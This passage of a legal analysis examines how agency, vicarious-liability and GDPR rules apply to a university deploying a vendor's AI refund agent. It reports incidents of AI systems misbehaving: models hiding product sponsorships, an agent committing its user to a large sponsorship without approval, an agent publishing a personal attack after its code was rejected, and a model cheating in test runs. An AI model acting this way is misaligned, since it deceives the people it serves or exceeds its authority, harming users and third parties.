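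This ruling doesn't contradict the agency theory. Control under Rule 34 depends on who can demand a document, whereas control under §1.01 depends on who can direct the work. A vendor may therefore be subject to the university's control and have no control over the university's data. The university probably controls those records under Rule 34 if it can demand them from the vendor, and it would then have to produce them if a student sued. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) adds that some of the companies the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead.

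Beeler also held that legal privilege protected Workday's bias tests, because the company's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice. A university that wants to check its vendor for bias should therefore plan to run its own tests, since the vendor may be entitled to withhold its results.

### Control without seeing the decision rules

Chang's essay attempts to give *Mobley* a firmer legal basis. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* that judges should no longer defer to government bodies' readings of ambiguous statutes, and in January 2025 the federal employment regulator withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Workday has since used *Loper Bright* to challenge another part of Lin's reasoning. Chang argues that the agency theory never depended on the regulator. Under *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), a word that Congress left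 undefined in a federal employment statute keeps its common-law meaning, and Chang finds that meaning for "agent" in §1.01.

Chang argues that an employer can satisfy the element of control even though it can't inspect the rules by which a vendor's model ranks candidates. In Chang's view, it is sufficient that the employer can terminate the contract, disable or reconfigure features, audit the outputs and override individual decisions. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for this arrangement, in which the employer hands over the moment-to-moment screening but keeps the right to control it.

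This is a persuasive reading of the Restatement. Auditing is a way to assess performance, reconfiguring and overriding are at least close to giving instructions, and termination ends the relationship. A client can't observe a lawyer's reasoning either, but under comment c the lawyer is still a legal agent.

The argument is weaker on the facts. Chang asserts that Workday's customers hold these four powers, but cites a comment in the Restatement rather than the terms of any customer's contract. Whether a particular customer may audit or override depends on its agreement and its version of the product.

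Chang also reads Lin's order as already applying the principle, although Lin relied on the delegated function and treated the absence of tight control as a reason to hold Workday liable. The two positions are compatible, because §1.01 requires much less than tight control. But if an appeals court accepts Chang's argument from *Darden*, the plaintiffs will have to prove an element that Lin never examined, which could make *Mobley* harder to win than it was under delegation alone. Chang is reassured that Lin, the California regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers agree, and counts them as three independent drafters. They are hardly independent, since the regulators finished their text after Lin's order and, as Chang points out, followed it closely.

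Chang argues that if recruiters almost never reject the software's recommendation, the vendor has in effect made the decision and is a legal agent, even though the recruiters formally have the last word. By the same reasoning, a bursar's office that approves every proposed refund with one click has delegated refund decisions to the vendor's system. The university can check whether this has happened by counting how often its staff change or refuse a proposal.

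The employment rules don't apply to the refund desk, because a refund isn't a hiring decision. They would apply if the university let the AI agent screen applicants for a job in the bursar's office. Student services fall under the ordinary common-law test, including its requirement of control.

### Control divided among several companies

Cheong and colleagues would object that no vendor can be the legal agent, because control is divided among too many companies for any one of them to qualify. The user also has no contract with most of them.

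Courts can still examine each relationship in the chain separately, as they do with chains of human firms. The first is between the university and the vendor, which have a contract. For that relationship, §1.01 concerns only the university's right to direct the vendor, however many other companies influence how the vendor performs.

Divided control does make those rights less effective. If the university instructs the vendor to keep using a certain model and the developer retires it, the vendor can't comply. The right to instruct then covers only what the vendor can do. A vendor that can't change its model or filters, and can't identify who does, may have so little power that a right to instruct it hardly counts as control over the work.

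Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents can't be loyal because their suppliers' interests are built into them. They cite a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. This is a serious worry about how well AI agents perform, but disloyalty doesn't prevent an agency from arising. A broker who takes secret commissions is still the client's legal agent, which is why the client can sue for breach of loyalty.

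### How far agency law fits the software

Kolt uses agency law to analyse AI agents without claiming that it applies to them directly. He reports an apparent consensus that software can't be a legal agent, but shows that the Restatement's support for this position is thin. Its comment classing programs as instruments begins with the words "at present", cites a single article from 2000 and omits earlier scholarship that took the opposite view. Legal scholars remain divided, and some would apply agency law more readily the more autonomous the software becomes.

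Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, gives a good reason not to treat the software as a legal agent. A principal generally isn't liable when a legal agent goes beyond its actual or apparent authority. If the software were a legal agent, the deployer could argue that it had exceeded its authority just when it did something unexpected and harmful. The deployer can't make that argument if the software is treated as an instrument. Desai and Riedl's reasons for not applying agency law to software don't extend to the vendor, which is a company and so can consent and be deterred by a penalty.

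Kolt raises a more serious concern about the capacity to assess an agent's work. Someone who hires an employee usually knows less about the candidate's abilities than the candidate does, and may struggle afterwards to tell whether the work was good. Kolt expects both problems with AI agents, and doubts that people can monitor software that works at great speed and scale. A right to audit may therefore satisfy §1.01 without catching mistakes. The university can check each refund amount against the schedule, but would find it much harder to check whether the AI agent had treated 3,000 worried students fairly and politely.

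### When the AI agent's words bind the university

Under agency law, a person can bind a principal in two main ways. *Actual authority* covers what the legal agent reasonably believes, when acting, that the principal wants. If the bursar tells a clerk to settle late-withdrawal complaints sensibly, and the clerk waives a $200 fee, the university has to accept the waiver even if the bursar would have refused it. Desai and Riedl note that a principal who grants broad discretion may later regret it but is still bound by reasonable uses of that discretion.

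*Apparent authority* depends on what the outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, based on something the principal did. Suppose the university gives the clerk the title of refunds officer but privately forbids her to approve refunds over $500. If she promises a student $800, the promise is within her apparent authority, because the title came from the university and the student couldn't know about the limit.

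Actual authority is hard to apply to software because it depends on the agent's reasonable beliefs, and a program has no beliefs for a court to judge. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act avoids this problem because, under §14, a contract can form through an "electronic agent" even if no individual knew of or reviewed its actions, whether it dealt with a person or another program. The university therefore can't escape a commitment merely because no staff member saw the email. The Act applies where both sides have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct, and §14 leaves the contract's terms to ordinary contract law.

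Under ordinary contract law, courts read the message as a reasonable student would understand it. A limit hidden in the AI agent's instructions has no effect against a student who couldn't see it, like the private limit on the clerk. A visible notice that the bursar's office must confirm any refund above $500 would help because it changes what the student can reasonably believe. Desai and Riedl point out that software can be better than people at disclosure, since its designers can make it state whom it acts for and the limits of its authority.

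The student can't profit from an obvious mistake either. If the AI agent offers her $80,000 for a course that cost $2,000, she has reason to know this is one, and a court would normally let the university withdraw.

The timing of the message also matters. If the student asks what she would get back, is told 80% and then drops the course, she has acted on the promise and has a good claim to the money. If she had already dropped the course when the AI agent offered more than the schedule allows, she has given nothing in return and may not have relied on the offer. The university might then be free to correct it, although it would be wise to do so quickly.

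### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A deployer can also be liable for false information when there is no binding promise. Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's website in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The site's chatbot told him that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to another page of the site that ruled out such claims after travel. Air Canada refused the discount, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

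The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. It saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. The tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages. Its decision doesn't bind other courts or establish that a chatbot can amend an airline's contracts, which the tribunal didn't need to decide. Even so, a correct refund schedule elsewhere on the university's website may not protect it from liability if an AI agent tells students something different.

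Some businesses honour their AI's mistakes. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose founder used AI for customer service and gave customers the prices it had quoted, even when they were wrong.

### The Davos sponsorship

An AI agent that negotiates can create much larger commitments. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses an episode that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. In the end he paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

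Yao considers the outreach authorised and the sponsorship unauthorised, but concedes that the wording of such a request can support either reading. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the AI agent ever asked Heyneman to approve the payment, and the best evidence is the log of their interaction. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility between a user and a developer, but it is less helpful against the businessman, who had no access to the log. For him, the questions would be whether the messages appeared to come from Heyneman or with his approval, and whether anything about them should have made him suspicious. If the AI agent was openly an assistant with no stated power to spend money, a careful counterparty might have asked for confirmation before relying on a promise of that size.

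No court has ruled on the episode, and Heyneman's payment looks more like a compromise than proof that the sponsorship bound him. Swiss law might have governed the deal in any case. A university would probably be in a worse position than Heyneman, because its AI agent writes from an office's official address about the matters that office handles.

### Both questions applied to the university

The table applies the two questions to each supply arrangement. The entry for arrangement B is based on a contract that lets the university direct the vendor's work and obtain full logs. A clause on pinned versions alone wouldn't give the university those rights.

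| | A: vendor's standard terms | B: negotiated contract | C: university runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on both sides | Yes, through the terms and use of the service | Yes, through the signed contract | None with the model developer beyond a public licence |
| Vendor acts on the university's behalf | Arguable; more likely if its system decides refunds and writes to students | Probable | No vendor |
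| University can assess the work | Partly, from what the product displays and its own payment records | Yes | Not applicable |
| University can instruct the vendor | Doubtful if it has only settings | Yes | Not applicable |
| University can end the relationship | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Vendor as legal agent | Uncertain | Probable | No |
| AI agent's promises to students | Can bind the university | Can bind the university | Can bind the university |

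The entry for arrangement C is consistent with Chang's finding that there is no agency between a company that publishes model weights and an employer that runs them itself. The developer never agreed to do anything for the university and takes no instructions from it.

If the vendor is a legal agent, it owes the university loyalty, reasonable care and relevant information. For example, it may not use what it learns from student records for its own ends without the university's consent. Desai and Riedl note that a principal must in turn reimburse costs that its legal agent incurs within its authority, including the legal costs of defending authorised acts. A university that insists on directing the vendor should keep a record of what it has authorised, since this would help to settle whether it owes the vendor anything if a student sues them both.

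## Respondeat superior: whether anyone in the arrangement counts as an employee

Agency law determines which promises the university has to keep, but a student's complaint may not involve a promise. If an engineer at the vendor carelessly changes a setting and the AI agent emails a student's medical certificate to another student, her claim is in *tort*, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation. She will probably want to sue the university rather than a software company she has never heard of. Respondeat superior would make the university liable only if the wrongdoer was its employee and acted within the scope of employment.

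The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) sets out both stages of this rule in §7.07. At the first stage, the worker must be a legal agent whose principal has at least a right to control the manner and means of the work. Unpaid workers can qualify. At the second, the employee must have acted within the scope of employment, which covers assigned work and anything else subject to the employer's control. The scope excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A refunds clerk who mistypes an account number is acting within the scope, but one who spends the afternoon settling a private quarrel probably isn't.

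### More control than agency requires

Judge Hartz (2020), writing for a federal appeals court in *Alfaro-Huitron v. Cervantes Agribusiness*, explained how far this test differs from the test for agency. In September 2011, the Cervantes family's farming businesses in New Mexico signed a one-page agreement with a labour contractor, WKI, for 15 workers a day during the chilli-packing season. WKI planned to bring the workers from Mexico under a visa programme that required it to offer the jobs to US workers first. Many qualified US workers applied, and WKI hired some of them. It then told the government that drought had left no work, an explanation that another farmer dismissed as nonsense. The workers sued Cervantes for breach of their contracts with WKI.

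The trial judge ruled for Cervantes because it had specified only the result and left WKI to decide how to recruit. Hartz reversed that ruling on the contract claim because the trial judge had used the test for employees, when the claim required only that WKI was Cervantes's legal agent. The one-page agreement listed the kind of workers, their number and their dates, and initial instructions like these can be enough control to create an agency relationship. Hartz decided only that a jury could find that WKI was a legal agent.

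The same facts would probably have protected Cervantes in a tort case. If WKI's recruiter had hit a pedestrian on the way to an interview, Cervantes could have argued that it had no say in how WKI's people did their work. A university under arrangement B could likewise be bound by the promises its vendor was authorised to make without being automatically liable for the vendor's careless engineering.

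### The ten factors applied to the vendor

"Manner and means" is vague, so many courts interpret it using ten factors from §220(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958). Hartz notes that New Mexico's courts still use them. The table applies them to the vendor, assuming again that the contract under B lets the university direct the vendor's work.

| Factor | A: vendor's standard terms | B: negotiated contract | Favours |
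|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the details of the work | University can change settings but can't direct the vendor's staff | University can direct what the vendor delivers; vendor decides how to build and run it | Contractor, less strongly under B |
| Distinct occupation or business | Vendor sells software to many customers | Same as A | Contractor |
| Whether such work usually has supervision | Usually not for running software; usually yes for issuing refunds | Same as A | Depends on what counts as the work |
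| Skill required | High | High | Contractor |
| Who supplies the tools and place of work | Vendor supplies servers and software; university supplies payment and records systems | Same as A | Mostly contractor |
| Length of the relationship | Open-ended subscription | Fixed term, perhaps several years | Employee, weakly |
| Payment by time or by job | Monthly fee or price per task | Whatever the two sides agree | Either |
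| Whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business | Yes, student services are | Same as A | Employee |
| What relationship the parties believe they are creating | Independent contractors, under most standard terms | Usually the same | Contractor |
| Whether the hirer is in business | Yes, in the sense that the university is a permanent organisation | Same as A | Employee, weakly |

A student's lawyer would describe the vendor's work as issuing refunds, which clerks have always done under supervision and which is part of a university's regular business. The vendor would describe it as running software. The vendor has the better argument, because its people write and maintain the system and never handle individual refunds. A monthly fee doesn't help the student's case much either, since it resembles rent at least as much as wages.

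Control usually counts for more than the other factors, and it favours the vendor under both arrangements. The wording of §7.07 does not rule out a company being an employee, but a firm that runs the same product for hundreds of customers is very unlikely to be one. Under C, there is no vendor to test.

All three arrangements include real employees. The bursar's staff who set the refund cap work for the university, and the university is liable if they set it carelessly and a student is wronged as a result. The engineer who changed the setting works for the vendor, which is liable for her in the same way.

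### An engineer on loan

Software vendors sometimes send an engineer to work at a customer's office during setup. If a vendor's engineer spends three months in the bursar's office and writes a faulty refund rule, either organisation could be her employer for that task.

In *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909), the US Supreme Court dealt with a similar arrangement on a dock. Standard Oil had hired a stevedore to load a ship and supplied him with a winch and a man to run it. The stevedore's signalman told the winchman when to hoist and lower. The winchman carelessly lowered a load onto one of the stevedore's men, who sued Standard Oil. The company argued that the winchman had been working for the stevedore at the time. The Court disagreed, reasoning that the signals gave the winchman information rather than orders. Standard Oil had hired and paid him, and only it could dismiss him.

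The same distinction applies to the engineer. If the bursar's office tells her the refund percentages and the dates of term, it is only giving her information, and she remains the vendor's employee. If it assigns her tasks each morning, tells her how to test each change and can send her home, a court could well treat her as the university's employee for the time being. The Restatement's commentary on lent workers favours holding liable whichever employer is better placed to prevent the injury.

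A contract clause may not settle who a worker's employer is. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a British port authority hired out a crane with its driver on terms that made the driver the hirer's servant. The House of Lords still held the port authority liable for the driver's carelessness, because the hirer could tell him what to lift but not how to work the crane. Renting an AI agent is fairly similar, since the university decides which requests the system handles while the vendor operates it.

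### Detailed standards without employment: the Domino's case

A university that negotiates well will impose detailed standards on its vendor, and may worry that this makes it an employer. A franchising case offers some reassurance. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 2014, Taylor Patterson alleged that an assistant manager had sexually harassed her at a pizza store. Daniel Poff owned the store and ran it under a franchise from Domino's. Poff went bankrupt, apparently after losing the franchise, and Patterson tried to hold Domino's liable.

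Domino's controlled much of how the store ran. Its manual covered food preparation, uniforms, grooming, delivery and cash handling, and its inspectors rated the store. When Poff reported the complaint, the Domino's area leader told him to get rid of the assistant manager. Poff testified that he felt he always had to say yes to her, and that a franchisee who didn't "play ball" might be out of business. But Poff hired and trained his own staff and wrote his own harassment policy. He suspended the assistant manager rather than dismissing him, and Domino's didn't penalise Poff for it.

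The court ruled for Domino's, by four votes to three according to *Who's in Control Here?* (Cobey, Rosenthal and Lotito). It held that a franchisor can be liable for a franchisee's employees only if it has a general right of control over matters such as hiring, direction, supervision, discipline and dismissal. A comprehensive operating manual isn't enough by itself.

The court distinguished a 1967 case in which the franchisor of an Arthur Murray dance studio was liable for prepaid lessons that a customer never received. That franchisor controlled everyone the studio employed, set minimum tuition rates, and could refund students itself and charge the studio.

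This suggests that a refund schedule, a style guide and regular audits won't make the vendor the university's employee, but a right to choose the vendor's engineers, set their daily tasks and have them dismissed might. The comparison has limits, because the case concerned harassment between a franchisee's employees and the court relied partly on a franchisor's need to protect its brand across thousands of stores. Courts in several other states look at control over the activity that caused the harm. That approach is riskier for a university whose staff approve every refund, although the university would be liable for a careless approval by its own staff anyway.

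### Putting the AI agent in the employee's place

Some scholars would apply respondeat superior by analogy to the software itself. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) compares an AI system to a *judgment-proof* worker, meaning one who has nothing for a court to seize. When such a worker injures someone, the victim turns to the principal. Lior would likewise have a human principal pay for damage done by an AI system, even if the principal was not at fault. She borrows an example from Jack Balkin, in which a rabbi is responsible for the harm done by his golem, a clay servant from Jewish legend.

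Her main reason is that the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, while the victim can do very little. She also considers rival comparisons with products, animals, slaves and electronic persons, and argues that under each of them a human ends up paying on behalf of something that can't pay.

Lior is proposing what the law should be. The proposal is less definite than it looks, because it assigns liability to "those in control" and accepts that there may be several of them. Under arrangement A, the vendor and the university share control, so a victim would know that someone must pay her but would still have to show whether one or both were liable.

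### Scope of employment without motives

Cheong and colleagues object to the analogy at its second stage. They mainly discuss whether the doctrine could make AI providers liable, but the objection applies equally to a university. An employer isn't liable for everything an employee does, and courts commonly draw the line by looking at human failings and purposes. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent doesn't get drunk or tired and has no personal motives, so the usual signs that a worker was acting outside the job are missing.

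An employee's motive matters greatly in US law. Employer-Employee Law's *Section 23 Restatement (Second) of Agency* (2008) summarises the test in §228 of the older Restatement. Conduct is within the scope of employment only if it is the kind of work the employee was hired to do, happens substantially within the permitted time and place, and is at least partly meant to serve the employer. Geistfeld (2024) concludes that this motive test "rules the land", even though it almost always prevents victims of workplace sexual assault from recovering damages from the employer. Exceptions are rare, and in July 2026 Judge Federico (2026) rejected a tenant's attempt to hold her landlord liable for an alleged rape by one of its employees. She had argued that his job helped him to commit it, but Federico called the exception she relied on "exceedingly narrow".

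By contrast, under the Arizona rule in AZ Common Law Causes of Action's *Respondeat Superior* (2011), an employee's conduct that furthers the employer's business can be within the scope of employment even if the employer expressly forbade it. By analogy, the university couldn't escape liability by showing that its instructions prohibited what the AI agent did.

The motive test gives absurd results when applied literally to software. An AI agent never acts for personal reasons, which suggests that it can never leave the scope of its employment. But it also has no intention to serve the university, which under the last sentence of §7.07(2) could put much of what it does outside the scope. Ayres and Balkin warn in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that rules that depend on intention might immunise the people who use software that has none. Gervais and Nay (2026) reply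 in *The Phantom Agent* that courts have never needed to look inside a mind, because they infer intentions from conduct or impute them, and could do the same for an AI agent.

A case that Cheong and colleagues cite also weakens their objection. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship in dry dock turned some valves and flooded the dock. He wasn't trying to serve the government. Judge Friendly held the government liable because crews returning drunk from shore leave are a foreseeable risk of running ships. A court could apply that reasoning to software without mentioning motive.

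A court would have to decide how specific the foresight must be. Although nobody could have predicted the exact email the AI agent sent, anyone could predict that it would sometimes send private documents to the wrong person. According to Yao, Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) argues for assessing foreseeability at roughly this general level. Geistfeld's finding suggests that most US courts would still ask about motive first.

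### Yao's test: what the log shows

Yao suggests another substitute for motive, though not as a direct reply to Cheong and colleagues. A court would read the log of the AI agent's work, find the step that caused the harm, and consider four things:

- whether a person had set an overall goal;
- whether a chain of stated subgoals and tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step;
- whether the step was within the AI agent's permissions;
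- whether the step was risky, for example because it was irreversible or affected an outsider, and the AI agent took it without asking for confirmation.

If the chain is intact but nobody authorised the step, Yao compares the AI agent to an independent contractor who chose a bad method. The person who set the goal generally isn't liable for the method, and responsibility moves to the developer or deployer that gave the AI agent such unrestricted tools. If the chain is broken, the AI agent has substituted a goal of its own, and Yao treats this as a frolic. The user is then no longer liable, and the developer is liable under product liability law. The last item on the list determines whether the AI agent should have asked for confirmation and doesn't affect this classification.

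If an AI agent gave a student a refund above the schedule because she pleaded hard, it would still be handling her request, though by a bad method. Its conduct would be harder to classify if it found her complaint on a public forum and posted her grades in reply.

In a similar case in February 2026, an AI agent wrote and published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, who maintains an open-source software project, after the project rejected the agent's code contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and write a blog, but had given it few instructions and didn't read the post before it appeared.

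Yao divides the incident into stages. The operator set a lawful goal and left the method to the AI agent, as with a contractor. When the agent responded to the rejection by attacking a person, it moved towards a frolic, because nothing in its instructions supported the attack. Publishing the post without review was again a matter of method, since the operator had authorised blogging. In Yao's view, the operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer may be primarily liable if the product allowed publication without a review step.

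The answer depends on how one describes the goal. The attack was a departure if the goal was to blog about coding work, but if the goal was to get contributions accepted, putting pressure on the man who rejected them was a means to that end. The same difficulty arises with human employees, but a court can ask an employee what he was trying to do and judge whether to believe him. An AI agent's account of its reasons is no better evidence here than the confession in the PocketOS case, so a court would have to rely mainly on the tool calls.

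The party that keeps the log may also have the most to lose from it. Yao would let courts draw adverse inferences from missing or selective logs. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against decided cases.

Even if courts adopted the framework, it might not help the university. Yao would release the user who set the goal from liability, but the university also configures the AI agent and issues its credentials, so it would have to defend the permissions it granted. DeMott's view that a malfunction is not a frolic is also closer to existing law than Yao's proposal. The log is mainly useful to a court as evidence of who was careless and when.

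### What a contractor label leaves open

Under §57 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Physical and Emotional Harm, a hirer generally isn't vicariously liable for an independent contractor's torts, but the surrounding sections, §55 to §65, set out several ways the hirer can still be liable.

The hirer is liable for its own negligence, including a careless choice of contractor. H2O, an online casebook, illustrates the equivalent rule in agency law, §7.05, with a pizza business that hires a delivery driver who it knows drives blindfolded. A university would be in a similar position if it did nothing after learning that its vendor had switched to a model that cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's test runs.

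Under §56, a hirer that keeps control over part of the work must use that control with reasonable care. If the university requires staff approval for refunds above $500 and a clerk approves them all without reading them, the university can be liable for the clerk's negligence. A contract that gives the contractor full control over its own people may not prevent such a claim. SHRM's *Appeals Court Finds No Joint Employer Relationship* describes a case in which a construction company had "sole and exclusive" control over its employees, but the plaintiff still argued that the firm that hired the company was liable under New Mexico's rules on safe premises. Those rules depend partly on whether an owner used its own control reasonably.

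The university is better off keeping the approval step and making sure somebody reads the requests. Giving up control isn't a safe alternative, since failing to supervise can itself be negligent.

Some duties are *non-delegable*: the hirer can pay someone else to do the work but remains liable if the contractor does it badly. Section 63 of the Restatement, on safeguards that a statute or regulation requires, is more relevant to a university than most of the Restatement's examples, such as blasting, which have nothing to do with refunds. Federal disability rules similarly prohibit a university that receives federal funds from discriminating, whether directly or through a contractor. If the AI agent doesn't work with a blind student's screen reader, the university can't defend itself by saying that accessibility was the vendor's job.

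These sections of the torts Restatement mainly concern physical harm, so a student whose only loss is $600 will usually need other grounds for a claim. Agency law provides some if the vendor is the university's legal agent. Under §7.04, a principal is liable for a tort that its legal agent commits with actual authority, even if the legal agent is an independent contractor. Section 7.08 extends this to torts committed with apparent authority, such as a false or defamatory statement that seems to come from the principal. An email from the bursar's office that wrongly accuses a student of fraud could fall under that rule.

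### The UK test: relationships akin to employment

English courts also use two stages, but the first is wider. An organisation can be vicariously liable for someone who is not its employee if their relationship is *akin to employment*. The right to control the manner and means of the work is only one consideration.

In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the bank had sent job applicants to a doctor, Gordon Bates, for medical examinations at his home. After his death, 126 people claimed damages for sexual assaults they said he had committed there. Although the bank had arranged the appointments and supplied the report form, the UK Supreme Court held that it wasn't vicariously liable, because Bates was in business on his own account. He received a fee for each report, could refuse work, and had other patients and clients.

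The Supreme Court restated the law in *BXB* (2023), which concerned an elder of a Jehovah's Witnesses congregation in Wales who had raped one of its members. Lord Burrows listed features that matter at the first stage, including payment, control, how integral the work is to the organisation, and whether there is a hierarchy. The elder was unpaid, but his role was akin to employment. The claim failed at the second stage, which requires a close connection between the wrong and what the person was authorised to do. The elder had committed the rape in his own home, when he wasn't acting as an elder.

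A software vendor with its own customers, prices and insurance resembles Bates, so a UK university would probably not be vicariously liable for it. A self-employed consultant who spends two years configuring the AI agent, works only for the university and reports to the bursar is much more like the elder, whatever label is used in her contract. If she carelessly exposed a student's file while changing the refund rules, the exposure would be closely enough connected with her work to make the university liable.

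## Data protection law: whether the vendor acts only on the deployer's instructions

If a consultant at the Madrid campus exposes a student's file, EU data protection law applies whether or not the consultant counts as the university's employee. The outcome depends on who decided why and how to use the student's data, and on whether everyone else followed that party's instructions.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, places most duties on the controller. Article 4(7) defines the controller as whoever decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how personal data is processed (the "purposes and means"). Article 4(8) defines the processor as whoever processes the data on the controller's behalf. Processing covers almost anything done with data, including opening an enrolment record or emailing a refund decision. Article 28 requires a contract between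 controller and processor. Article 29 forbids the processor, and anyone working under the authority of the controller or processor, to process the data except on the controller's instructions, unless EU or national law requires it. The UK kept these definitions when it left the EU.

The main guidance on the two roles is *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. Under the guidelines, the roles depend on what each party actually does. A vendor that decides for itself why it uses student data is a controller even if the contract calls it a processor.

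The university is a controller because it decided to pay refunds and to use an AI agent to do so. This is true even though it had no say in the vendor's terms. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company stores customer data with a large cloud provider on standard terms it can't negotiate. The company is still the controller because it chose the provider for its own purposes, and the provider is a processor as long as it only stores the data on the company's behalf. A controller also doesn't need access to the data, so the university is responsible for what the logs contain even if only the vendor can open them.

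### Which decisions the vendor may take

A processor may make some decisions itself. The EDPB distinguishes between *essential means*, which the controller must decide, and *non-essential means*, which it can leave to the processor. Essential means include which data the processor uses, whom the data are about, how long it keeps them and who gets access. Non-essential means are practical matters such as the choice of software and the details of security.

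A payroll bureau, for example, may choose its own software and decide which of its staff handle the account. The employer tells it whom to pay, how much, by what date and how long to keep the records. If the bureau decided to keep salary records for an extra ten years, it would be making a decision that belongs to the employer.

On this reasoning, the vendor can often change the AI model without asking the deployer. A model is software, and if the new version runs on the same company's servers and handles the same records for the same purpose, the essential means haven't changed. The guidelines don't discuss AI models, but this inference follows fairly directly from their treatment of software. The vendor would need to ask before switching from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one if a new company would then receive student data, because who receives the data is one of the essential means.

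The GDPR therefore doesn't itself require a pinned version, although the university has good reasons to want one. The university must be able to show that the processing complies with the law, and the EDPB expects it to be fully informed about the means of processing. If a new model starts sending refund decisions to the wrong students, the university can't defend itself to a regulator by saying that the vendor chose the model.

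### What the AI agent chooses while it works

The payroll bureau knows in advance which records it will need, but an AI agent may work this out during the task. Suppose a student in Madrid asks for a late refund because she was ill. The agent might use a different calculator tool, which is only a choice of software. It might also open her medical notes or send her message to an outside translation service. Those two choices concern essential means, because the first changes the kind of data involved and the second adds a recipient.

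The law treats the AI agent only as a tool, so a regulator would have to attribute its choices to an organisation, most obviously by looking at who set the range of options. If the university gave the agent access to medical notes and told it to consult whatever records might help, the university decided to use those notes, perhaps unlawfully. If an update added the translation tool and nobody at the university approved it, the vendor chose the recipient.

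The university can keep these decisions for itself by approving a list of tools, records and outside services before the AI agent starts work. The agent's choices within that list then look like the discretion any processor has in carrying out instructions. It would be better still for the university to give the agent credentials that don't allow access to the medical notes.

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority (the AEPD) says a controller should first ask what its relationship with each outside organisation would be if people did the same work, and then look for any additional processing that the software introduces. The table applies this method to the refund desk. Its entry for the bank comes from the EDPB's guidelines, which treat a bank as a controller because it decides for itself what data it needs to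 make a payment and how long to keep them.

| Outside organisation | What it receives | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Website with exchange rates | No personal data, and nothing that identifies the user | None |
| Vendor that hosts the AI agent | Enrolment records and students' messages | Processor |
| Company that hosts the model for the vendor | Extracts from the same records and messages | Processor, as the vendor's subcontractor |
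| University's bank | Student's name, account number and refund | Separate controller |
| Insurer that covers the student's fees | Proof that she dropped the course | Separate controller |

The vendor's entry follows the AEPD's view that a company providing an AI agent as a service is a processor to the extent that it handles personal data within the customer's original processing. If the AI agent runs entirely on the university's machines, as it can under arrangement C, there is no outside party to classify unless the agent sends a student's message to someone else's service.

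An AI agent can also create relationships that nobody planned. The AEPD warns that an agent might give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf, perhaps just to access a news service. It expects the controller to prevent agents from giving consent automatically without some check. The university should also map its data flows, showing every outside party and its role.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office takes a similar position in its January 2026 report on agentic AI. It says organisations are responsible for the data protection compliance of the AI agents they develop, deploy or integrate, and lists uncertainty about who is the controller and who is the processor as one of the technology's new risks.

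### The contract that Article 28(3) requires

The controller and the processor are both responsible for having a written contract, and a regulator can fine either of them if there is none. Fines for breaching Article 28 can reach €10 million or, for a business, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The contract must describe the work specifically. For the Madrid campus, it could state that the vendor calculates and pays refunds to students who drop courses, using their enrolment dates, fees and bank details, for as long as the service lasts. According to the EDPB, a contract that describes the data only as "personal data" is too vague, and merely repeating the GDPR's wording isn't enough. Article 28(3) also requires the terms in the table.

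| Required term | What the Madrid campus needs | A: vendor's standard terms | B: negotiated contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented instructions | A written record of what the vendor may do with which data, and approval of changes to essential means | Fails if an update changes essential means without notice | Can meet, if the university can refuse a change |
| Confidentiality | A duty of secrecy for everyone at the vendor who can see the data | Can meet | Can meet |
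| Security | A description of the measures, and approval before they change | Fails if the vendor changes them without approval | Can meet |
| Subcontractors | Written authorisation in advance, with notice of changes and time to object | Fails if the vendor only updates a web page | Can meet |
| Assistance | Help with students' requests, data breaches and risk assessments | Depends on the terms and on what the product can export | Can meet |
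| Deletion or return | A choice between the two when the service ends | Depends on the terms and on whether deletion covers the AI agent's memory | Can meet |
| Information and audit | Proof of compliance, and a right to inspect | Fails if the terms rule out inspections | Can meet |

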